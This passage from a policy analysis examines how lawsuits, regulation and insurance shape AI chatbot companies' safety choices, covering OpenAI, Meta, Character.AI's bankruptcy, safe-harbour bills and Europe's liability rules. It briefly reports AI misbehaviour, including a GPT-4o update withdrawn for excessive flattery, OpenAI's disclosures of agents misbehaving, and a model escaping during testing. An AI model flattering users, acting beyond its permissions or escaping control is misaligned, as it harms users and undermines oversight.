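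The evidence of a link between lawsuits and safety changes is stronger for OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued the company. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it released on September 29. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as the times of day they are active, and it applies a teenager's settings to anyone it thinks is probably under 18.

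The release came five weeks after the Raines sued, which suggests that the suit at least sped it up. But government pressure may also have contributed. The day before the suit, 44 state attorneys general had written to chatbot companies about children's safety. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protected minors.

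Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as calling its measures "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects "more conservative than our peers". Its announcement cited news reports and regulators' questions but did not credit the lawsuits, and a company still defending itself in court has good reason not to. But regulation is at least as plausible a cause as litigation. California had adopted a law on companion chatbots on October 13, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors on October 28, the day before Character.AI announced the change. Giella adds that the company announced further measures in 2026, including stronger monitoring of conversations and a way for users to block each other.

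Developers have made similar changes when no family had sued them over a death. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those rules, and two weeks later it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers.

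The last column of this table is a judgment, based mostly on timing and on what each company said.

| Date | What the company did | What had just happened | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update | Users complained publicly | Publicity and its own judgment |
| August 2025 | Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers | Reuters published the internal rules | Publicity |
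| September 2025 | OpenAI released parental controls | The Raine suit and its news coverage | Litigation, together with publicity |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors | Several suits, regulators' questions and new bills | Regulation and litigation |
| January 2026 | Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters | New Mexico's trial was days away | Unclear, perhaps the state's suit |
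| February 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Many suits over the model, but few remaining users | Unclear |

The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts came in March 2026, after everything in the table, so they couldn't have caused any of it. The verdict against Tesla came in August 2025, but nothing public connects it to a change in a chatbot. On this evidence, juries were at most part of the reason to take the Raine suit and others like it seriously.

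It is also hard to rule out that the companies acted on their own judgment rather than because of lawsuits. According to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*, the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm testified in Tennessee that Meta's efforts to protect children also protect its profits. A defense witness has an obvious reason to say this, but it is plausible because parents choose which apps their children may use.

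Chatbot developers that have been sued cannot easily be compared with those that have not, in the way researchers compared states with and without damages caps. There are few large developers, and the unsued ones follow the cases against the others.

### Whether harm fell

No developer appears to have published evidence that these changes reduced deaths or injuries. OpenAI came closest in October 2025, when it reported results from more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. A new version of GPT-5 gave replies that met OpenAI's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version.

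That substantial improvement in the model's behavior looks like a real safety investment, because OpenAI changed the model as well as testing it. But OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the conversations, and a better reply does not always lead to a better outcome. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its users in a given week, or 1.2 million of about 800 million at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of them a better reply helped.

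Parental controls work only for families that turn them on, and few minors have used similar tools on social media. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design* summarizes internal documents from American lawsuits. Often fewer than 2% of minors used safety tools such as screen-time limits and break reminders. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not opt in to its "take a break" feature. A company that releases a safeguard it expects almost nobody to use can point to it in front of a jury, even though it prevents very little harm.

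Age estimation avoids this problem because it applies to everyone, although it will misclassify some teenagers as adults and vice versa. A full ban on open-ended chat for minors depends even more on age estimation. Some of the teenagers Character.AI turned away may also have moved to chatbots with weaker safeguards, which would make the ban look more effective in the company's own figures than it was.

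A developer could learn more about how well a safeguard works by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing the two groups. But if the safeguard failed, the company would have created a record that it knew users were still in danger.

### Meta's research in court

Tennessee has already used Meta's own research against it in court. Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports that when the trial opened in July 2026, the state's attorney general told jurors that employees had learned of harm to teenagers through a systematic research program, but that the public "warning never came". Without the research, the state could have said much less about what Meta knew.

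According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Meta found in 2023 that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly two million minors in three months, and that 22% of the recommendations led to a follow request. The institute compared internal findings like this one with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok had published under European law, and found that the companies' public claims consistently differed from their private data.

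A senior Meta data analyst told the Tennessee jury that such research should stay private because a famous leak had shown how it could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" by outsiders, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The analyst objected to publishing research but not to doing it, which was an awkward position in a case about concealment. Research on harm that a company keeps private becomes the main evidence against it in a consumer protection trial, but publishing everything makes the same findings available to every injured user's lawyer.

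The evidence on whether Meta cut back the research itself is mixed. In September 2025 current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes veto research on young people's safety in virtual reality. They said this started after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies to the press in 2021. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality business since 2022. The following month a judge in the District of Columbia found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta called these routine discussions with lawyers and said it had not deleted any findings.

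If the judge was right, the threat of litigation shaped Meta's records, but it is harder to say that litigation started the practice. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Plaintiffs say Meta dropped the project instead of following up on the result, while Meta says the method was flawed. At the time, the large wave of suits over teenagers' mental health had not yet begun. A company may abandon research because it dislikes the findings, or because it fears bad press more than lawsuits.

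### System cards as evidence

AI developers publish much more about their products' faults than social media companies did. OpenAI and its competitors release a system card for each major model, which describes how they tested the model, what went wrong and which risks remain. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that these reports can help plaintiffs. Its example is an Illinois suit in which the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of the unauthorized practice of law because ChatGPT told a woman that her attorney's advice was wrong.

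OpenAI might invoke Section 230, but it would struggle to present itself as a neutral carrier of other people's words because its system card describes in detail how it shapes and filters ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has also published research on why language models confidently state falsehoods, and on a training method that rewards answers users like. A plaintiff could use that research to show that the company foresaw the kind of error that caused the harm.

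OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably answer that the system card warned users about the remaining risks, which would help the company against a claim of failure to warn. Stanford Law School anticipates this answer and replies that courts will care about what OpenAI built rather than what it disclosed. That reply seems right for a design claim but too strong for a warning claim, though a system card may be a weak warning, since few people read it before asking ChatGPT a question.

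A developer may know that models sometimes make things up without knowing that a particular model recommends dangerous doses of acetaminophen. Stanford Law School concludes that developers cannot call the failures unpredictable, citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that they barely understand how their systems reach an answer. But a developer that cannot explain its model may foresee that the model will fail without foreseeing how. Jurors would still have to decide whether that general knowledge obliged the company to do something it had not done.

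Olson expects records of internal warnings, testing and product decisions to shape what juries and judges find about AI companies. Olson also points out that plaintiffs will be able to quote AI executives' public warnings of catastrophe.

Lawyers who defend companies commonly advise engineers to write down facts, leave out speculation, and record how the company resolved each concern. They also suggest running sensitive investigations through lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege may keep the discussions out of court. But privilege protects requests for legal advice, not the underlying facts, and a District of Columbia judge denied it to Meta under an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. A company must also keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a suit. Of this advice, recording how concerns were resolved is the most likely to improve safety, because somebody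 first has to resolve them, while the rest mainly changes what a jury will read.

### Disclosures that continue

AI developers still publish their failures, which they presumably wouldn't do if fear of juries governed what they wrote. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Eight states cited admissions of this kind when they sued the company that month, so the legal risk of publishing is no longer theoretical. Whether OpenAI keeps publishing at the same rate will help show if that risk deters disclosure.

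System cards are now weaker evidence of voluntary openness. Developers began publishing them by choice, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to state officials. These developers must therefore disclose this information regardless of how their lawyers think a jury would react to it.

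SB 53 does little to protect research on everyday injuries. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer can comply fully and still decide not to study whether long conversations with its chatbot make depressed users worse, which is the kind of research Meta's experience discourages most.

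### Models and features withdrawn

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it within days for paying customers who protested. The Raines sued later that month over their son's conversations with GPT-4o, and other families made similar complaints about it. OpenAI kept the model available until February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Low use is enough to explain the retirement, though the suits may have contributed. A company that mainly feared a jury would hardly have kept selling access to the model for almost six months after the first family sued.

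Meta said it was pausing teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. If so, the pause was closer to a safety investment than to a withdrawal, because Meta was using the time to change the product. But the pause began shortly before New Mexico's trial over children's safety, where Meta could have helped its case by saying that teenagers no longer had access.

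Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors removed a danger that the company evidently had not managed to control in other ways, along with whatever companionship or entertainment most young users had found in those chats.

There is little sign that companies across the industry are pulling back. Companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times their revenue in the first quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The lawsuits began midway through that period. Liability has not driven companies out of this market the way it drove vaccine makers out of theirs, though revenue might have grown even faster without the lawsuits, and the total doesn't show which products companies decided not to launch.

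### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI and the first chatbot company that families sued over a death, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Reports attribute the bankruptcy to more than litigation. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasizes high development costs and puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

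Court filings make it possible to roughly separate the two problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects the main figures, most of them from the chief executive's declaration as reported by 404 Media. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue from all sources had peaked at $5.3 million a month. Even if the company had earned that much every month and paid no legal fees, these two costs would have exceeded its revenue by about $4.2 million a month.

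By August, Character.ai was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. If its computing and salary costs were close to their average, all other expenses, including rent, marketing and legal bills, came to at most about $4.8 million. Legal bills therefore made up at most about half of the monthly loss, and probably much less. That limit would be slightly higher if monthly revenue exceeded $5.3 million, as PYMNTS says, instead of peaking there. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

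The lawsuits could also have hurt Character.AI beyond its legal bills. According to Bot Mutiny, Koebler argues that larger AI companies have similar costs but can raise new money or subsidize AI from advertising. Investors may have been less willing to fund Character.AI's losses while it faced an unknown number of claims. The company presumably also lost some users when it ended open-ended chat for minors, who held about 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts.

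Character.AI had already cut its computing costs from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025, partly by adapting freely available models instead of developing its own. Employees left because they doubted that it would survive. On balance, it looks like a failing company whose decline was worsened by litigation, rather than a sound business that left the market for fear of juries. Its service also stayed online throughout, so it did not withdraw in the ordinary sense.

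The sale shows that a verdict could have added little by then. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement, gives the winning bid for the platform as more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), from The News International, puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney will pay another $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A judgment as large as the one against Tesla would have been more than four times the total, and other creditors were already waiting to be paid.

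Much of the money made from Character.AI had also left through a deal with Google. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, returned to Google in 2024 as part of the deal, which was worth $2.7 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Garcia sued weeks later and named both founders and Google as defendants, so leaving did not protect the founders from being sued. But a start-up's founders may still give less weight to a verdict that will probably arrive after they have sold their stake.

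The bankruptcy also puts existing safeguards at risk. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the buyer is a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, and that a judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it. The sale includes users' private chats and the risk scores that Character.AI assigned to users it flagged. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the agreement proposed before the auction did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, and also argued that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that state laws require. Character.AI's chief executive says the new owner is committed to the company's safety standards. A court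 hearing on the sale was due in December.

### What companies tell investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, contains one of the longest accounts of legal and other risks that an AI developer has published. The account runs to 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) and 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing before its own share sale (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan).

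This warning is poor evidence that Anthropic expects to lose in front of juries. Companies list risks partly because shareholders can sue them for leaving one out, so a long list is a precaution against litigation. Such warnings also predate the chatbot suits. In 2018, years before ChatGPT existed, Microsoft told investors that flawed AI could bring legal liability.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates the danger. In this reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary, and plays down how much it would pay for safety to sound like a normal company. A juror might want to punish a company for being unwilling to sacrifice profits for safety, even though such a sacrifice might worry shareholders.

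Anthropic warned in the filing that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. The warning to investors is sensible, since a rival that tests less may release sooner. In a future trial, a plaintiff's lawyer could present it as an admission that the company weighed safety against sales, much as lawyers did with Ford's and General Motors' memos. Anthropic could answer that it disclosed the competitive risk of testing and did the testing anyway, if its records supported that.

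The filing also shows that verdicts of the usual size could not make Anthropic judgment-proof. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and the whole *Benavides* verdict would be about 0.2% of that. The company has promised far more than its cash for future computing, so not all of the cash is available for damages, but it could still pay for almost any injury to a single person. Investors would worry most about thousands of similar claims, or one disaster.

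### Whether insurers cover AI

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

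These exclusions matter most to deployers. Suppose the start-up that built the medicine app did have insurance, but the policy contained one of the new exclusions. The man whose liver failed could collect nothing from the insurer, and under joint and several liability the developer would again have to pay the start-up's share. A developer that supplies thousands of such companies therefore has a reason to require them to carry insurance that covers AI.

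Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. For example, a policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% at the assessment to 85% later. This gives the customer a reason to monitor and maintain the tool's performance. The policy would not cover claims over a model that had always given one dangerous answer in 50,000, because its performance would not have declined.

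For the largest developers, the problem is the amount of insurance cover. People familiar with OpenAI's insurance told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had up to $300 million in cover for AI risks, although another source put the figure much lower. A verdict as large as the one in *Benavides* would use up about four-fifths of $300 million. A developer that pays most of its own losses has more reason to prevent them, but it also goes without the outside inspection that an insurer with a large sum at stake might demand.

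Anthropic told investors that insurers might lack both the capacity and the expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes. Expertise is scarce, EconoFact explains, because insurers normally set prices from past losses, but AI changes so fast, and people use it so widely, that past losses are often a weak guide to the most important future ones. Cyber insurers faced a similar problem, and needed technical knowledge and often intrusive access to a customer's internal systems. As cyberattacks multiplied and data accumulated, they offered customers more cover and better advice on protecting themselves.

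AI insurers could learn from failures as anesthesiologists' insurers did if developers shared detailed records of them, including those that hurt nobody. Anesthesiologists' insurers had such records and could remove the names. But a developer that gives an insurer its incident logs today has to assume that a plaintiff may eventually ask for them too.

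## Legal rules that could change the incentive

When a developer hesitates to show an insurer its incident logs, it is reacting to rules that judges and legislators can change. These rules have become a political issue because the Trump administration has rejected new AI safeguards and wants to rely heavily on liability instead. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. But few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful its developer has to be.

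### Splitting the trial

In Kaley's case against Meta and YouTube, the Los Angeles jurors first decided on fault and compensation, then considered how much to punish the companies in a second phase. California law keeps evidence of a company's wealth out of the first phase if the company asks. Federal judges may split a trial this way but don't have to.

Defense lawyers like this rule because it keeps a company's wealth from influencing jurors' decision on fault. MacCoun's experiments suggest that wealth has little influence on that decision anyway, so the benefit may be small. Splitting the trial also doesn't keep a memo like Ford's from jurors deciding fault, because what a company knew is relevant to fault as well as punishment. Plaintiffs' lawyers object that two phases take more of an injured person's time and money. That is a serious problem if witnesses have to testify twice, but much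 less so if the second phase deals only with the size of the punishment.

### Letting judges set punitive damages

In Kansas, the jury decides whether a company deserves punitive damages and the judge decides how much. Connecticut does the same in product liability cases and limits punitive damages to twice the compensation. This division makes sense if, as Kahneman and colleagues found, people agree on how outrageous a company's conduct was but not on how much it should pay. Hastie and Viscusi would go further and give judges the whole decision.

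Judges' punitive awards follow compensation more closely than juries' awards do, although judges hear different cases. Letting judges set the amount of punitive damages would not reduce hindsight bias in the decision to punish, which stays with the jury. It may also conflict with the right to a jury trial. Ohio's highest court struck down a similar law for that reason in 1994, but Kansas's highest court had upheld one in 1993.

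If judges' awards averaged the same as juries' but varied less, the main benefit would be that a company that could not survive the largest verdicts would have less reason to withdraw a useful product.

### Telling jurors to judge by what was known

Negligence already depends on what a company could have known at the time, so a judge can tell jurors this without any change in the law. Warnings about hindsight have had mixed results in experiments. An instruction might work better if it gave jurors a specific task, such as writing down the failure rate the developer measured before release and the safeguards available at the time.

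Instructing jurors to consider only what the company knew would reward developers for not testing. Instructing them to also consider what it should have discovered avoids this problem, and is consistent with Lempert's point that an accident can reveal what a competent developer would have found.

### Rule 407 and later fixes

After an accident, a company may worry that fixing the product will look like an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses this worry by barring plaintiffs in federal court from using a safety measure taken after the injury to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. Plaintiffs can still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

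Suppose the medicine app's developer adds a dose check in March. The man injured in February can't use the check to prove fault. A woman whom the app injures in April can tell jurors about the check because it came before her injury, and she may argue that it shows the company knew of the danger. Many courts also hold that the rule covers only the fix, not the investigation that led to it, so jurors may see a developer's report on why its model failed even if the court excludes evidence of the repair.

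California has a similar rule, but its highest court decided in 1974 that it does not apply to strict product liability claims. The court reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits just to keep one jury from hearing about the repair. That reasoning is convincing for a common failure in a popular product, but less so for a rare one, where the company may expect few further suits. Families suing OpenAI in California may therefore be able to show jurors the safeguards it added later, at least on their design claims.

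### A privilege for safety research

A legal privilege could go further than Rule 407 and keep a company's internal safety research out of court altogether. American courts have mostly refused to recognize a general privilege of this kind. Hospitals have a limited one under a 2005 federal law, which protects safety analyses they prepare for patient safety organizations but not patients' original medical records.

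The privilege is meant to stop jurors from treating a company's efforts to investigate risks as proof of wrongdoing. In the earlier example, a developer skipped a worthwhile test for a hidden fault because some juries would have read the report as proof of conscious disregard. The developer would run that test if the privilege applied.

The same privilege could protect a company that finds a danger and ignores it. Suppose a routine test has revealed a fault that would cost $0.5 million to fix and cause $1 million of expected harm if left alone. If jurors will see the test report and hold the company liable, fixing the fault is cheaper. If they can't see it, and find the company liable after only 40% of accidents, leaving the fault in place costs the company an expected $0.4 million, so it has no financial reason to fix it. Lawyers could also label ordinary business discussions as safety research,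 much as Meta's lawyers treated their edits to a presentation as privileged advice.

A narrower privilege could protect a company's analysis but not the underlying logs, and the privilege could end if the company failed to fix or disclose a serious danger within a set time. The anesthesiologists' project is evidence that a profession can learn from its failures without stopping patients from suing.

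The federal government is trying a related idea. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force threatened developers with unspecified consequences if they delayed reporting incidents, according to Eastland. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force shifted to urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That would presumably leave private lawsuits unaffected, so a company would still have to worry about how a jury might view its report.

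### Protection for companies that pass an audit

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. The policy researcher Dean Ball proposes one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that chose to join and passed its audit would owe nothing in tort when its customers misused its models to harm others.

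Ball objects to juries partly because they have no expertise in AI and would set the first real standards for it, in whatever order accidents reached court. He also worries that plaintiffs would sue the richest company involved rather than the one most to blame. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers generally aren't liable when customers use the service to commit crimes.

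A developer would lose the protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the protection would not cover a model that escaped during the company's own tests. Consumer protection suits like New Mexico's against Meta could still go ahead. But it would be hard to decide what counts as "misuse". OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, while his parents argue that the product itself was dangerous.

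Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient auditor. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent auditor's license, which would end the protection for all its clients. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid an auditor that others were using to cut corners. The threat may be less credible once one auditor covers most of the industry, because revoking its license would also expose many careful companies to lawsuits.

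The value of the audit depends on what the auditor checks. If the developer in the $100 million example has to take moderate care to pass, it spends $1 million on safety, as it would if juries made no mistakes. If it can pass with $0.3 million of paperwork and no extra care, it does that instead, and people injured through misuse can sue only the customer.

Ball also suggests weaker versions. Full protection could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, or for all claims, courts could presume that certified developers took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Plaintiffs already have to prove negligence, so the effect of this rebuttable presumption would depend on how much extra evidence courts demanded. It could still help a careful company, since Viscusi's mock jurors gave companies no credit for using the regulator's own figure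 for the value of a life.

### Recent bills on audits and safe harbors

An early version of California's SB 813 was a bill of this kind, giving certified models a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in civil cases, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill stalled in 2025 and that Fathom planned to change the type of legal protection the bill offered.

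Governor Gavin Newsom signed a later version on September 9, 2026. A summary from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, lists working groups on standards and voluntary assessments by independent organizations, but no protection from lawsuits. A company could still show jurors a good assessment. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) notes that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that separate state standards would further fragment regulation.

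Illinois considered a much more generous safe harbor in SB 3444. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) explains that a developer would not be liable for certain catastrophes if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covered events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage (PPC Land, 2026). A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore have avoided liability for such an event by publishing the reports.

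Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Steptoe's (2026) list of state AI laws enacted by August 3 includes neither bill, though it does include a different Illinois safety law, SB 315.

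Other states are moving toward independent audits, some more cautiously than others:

- Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot program for voluntary verification, according to Fathom.
- Virginia ordered a study of the idea, due by November 1, 2026, under the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*.
- An Ohio draft would give developers that complete the process a rebuttable presumption in court, according to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing.

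In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to create a market of independent verifiers (Fathom, 2026). Their separate draft, the Great American AI Act, relies on penalties rather than protection. It would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans and submit to audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

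### Required insurance

Legislators could bar developers or deployers from operating without enough insurance to pay for the harm they might cause. This rule, which Weil and others support, would address companies' inability to pay rather than jurors' mistakes.

Insurance improves safety only if the premium depends on how much care the company takes. For the $100 million accident, a fair premium would be $4 million with no care and $2 million with moderate care. Moderate care itself costs $1 million, so the company would spend $3 million in total with moderate care and $4 million with none. If the insurer can't tell how much care the company takes and charges $3 million either way, moderate care raises the company's total to $4 million, so it stops taking care.

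A requirement to carry insurance can become a ban if no insurer will sell the cover. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are already pulling back, and proposes government measures to build up the market. American nuclear law offers one solution. It requires the operator of a large reactor to buy about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner must contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about the safety of other owners' reactors. The law also caps what the industry owes, which limits the deterrent against the worst disasters.

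### No-fault compensation funds

Congress replaced most vaccine lawsuits with a fund in 1986, and legislators could do the same for some AI injuries. New Zealand compensates most accident victims this way and bars them from suing for the same loss. People injured by AI wouldn't have to prove fault, so hindsight bias and anger at internal memos wouldn't affect what they received. A fund may also waste less. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid out in tort cases but 85% of the money in the vaccine program.

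*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a fund to supplement lawsuits. It would pay when nobody could have foreseen the harm, or when suing would be too difficult or expensive. The AI industry would provide at least part of the money, on the model of schemes that protect customers when a bank fails.

If every developer pays the same levy, however, none saves money by making its own model safer. The fund could instead charge each developer according to the injuries its systems cause. American workers' compensation sets large employers' premiums in a similar way, and Moore and Viscusi found that workers' compensation substantially reduced deaths at work. Workplace injuries are much easier to attribute than harm from chatbots, so an AI fund might spend much of its time deciding which developer's levy to raise. If a fund replaced lawsuits altogether,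 the public would also lose access to the internal documents that discovery brings out.

### Strict liability and Europe's new rules

Under strict liability, jurors don't decide whether a company's precautions were reasonable, so hindsight bias can't distort that decision, although they still decide causation and damages. Besides Weil, supporters include the law professor Deven Desai, who argues in the November 2026 article *‘Strict liability’* that the rule would shift risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

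Holding AI companies liable without proof of negligence may be popular. In a poll reported in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, 79% of respondents said companies definitely or probably should be liable if following a chatbot's advice led to harm. But 75% wanted chatbots that give medical advice to meet the same legal standards as licensed advisers, and doctors are generally liable only if they were negligent.

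The Argument's article supports broad liability but points out that a company liable for any medical advice would probably stop giving it, so some users would miss a warning to go to the emergency room. Supporters of strict liability can reply that a company will keep any service that earns more than it pays for the harm it causes. This reasoning works poorly for a free or cheap chatbot, because users get most of the benefit and the company's revenue doesn't reflect it. Strict liability for harm to bystanders avoids much of this problem, since bystanders get none of the benefit and never agreed to the risk.

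Recent federal proposals would make suits easier without imposing strict liability for every injury. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. This would settle the dispute over whether AI counts as a product. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the act would apply to suits filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. Covering earlier harm would help victims, but it can't make a company's past conduct safer. In October 2026, Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

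The European Union will soon apply stricter liability rules in a system where judges, not juries, decide. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

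Several of the directive's rules make paperwork less useful as a defense. If a company refuses a court order to hand over evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company remains responsible for defects caused by missing safety updates that were within its control. In most countries, though, it can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

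The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so European companies have less reason to fear one enormous award. They may also have less reason to invest in safety if many victims never sue. No court has yet applied the new rules. Future differences between European and American products would be hard to attribute to the absence of juries, because European regulation differs too.

### Which rules reward better paperwork

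A rule gives a company a good incentive for safety if the company gains by reducing risk and can't get the same gain by improving its paperwork. The table applies this test to each rule, assuming the company can pay damages.

| Rule | Does lowering the risk bring the company an extra gain? | Can paperwork alone bring the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Split trials | No, careful and careless companies both benefit | No |
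| Judge-set punitive damages | Only if judges reward care better than juries | Possibly, if the records impress the judge |
| Instructions on what was known | Yes, if they include what the company should have discovered | Yes, if they cover only what it knew |
| Rule 407 | Yes, it removes a legal cost of fixing the product | No, a useless fix brings little benefit |
| Research privilege | Only if the company acts on the research | Yes, unless the privilege ends when a known danger goes unfixed |
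| Safe harbor for published reports | No | Yes |
| Safe harbor for audited companies | Yes, if auditors test the product | Yes, if auditors mainly read documents |
| Required insurance | Yes, if premiums follow the risk | Yes, if insurers rely on documents |
| No-fault fund | Yes, if each company's levy follows the harm it causes | Not with that kind of levy, except in disputes over causation |
| Strict liability | Yes | Only in disputes over causation or defects |

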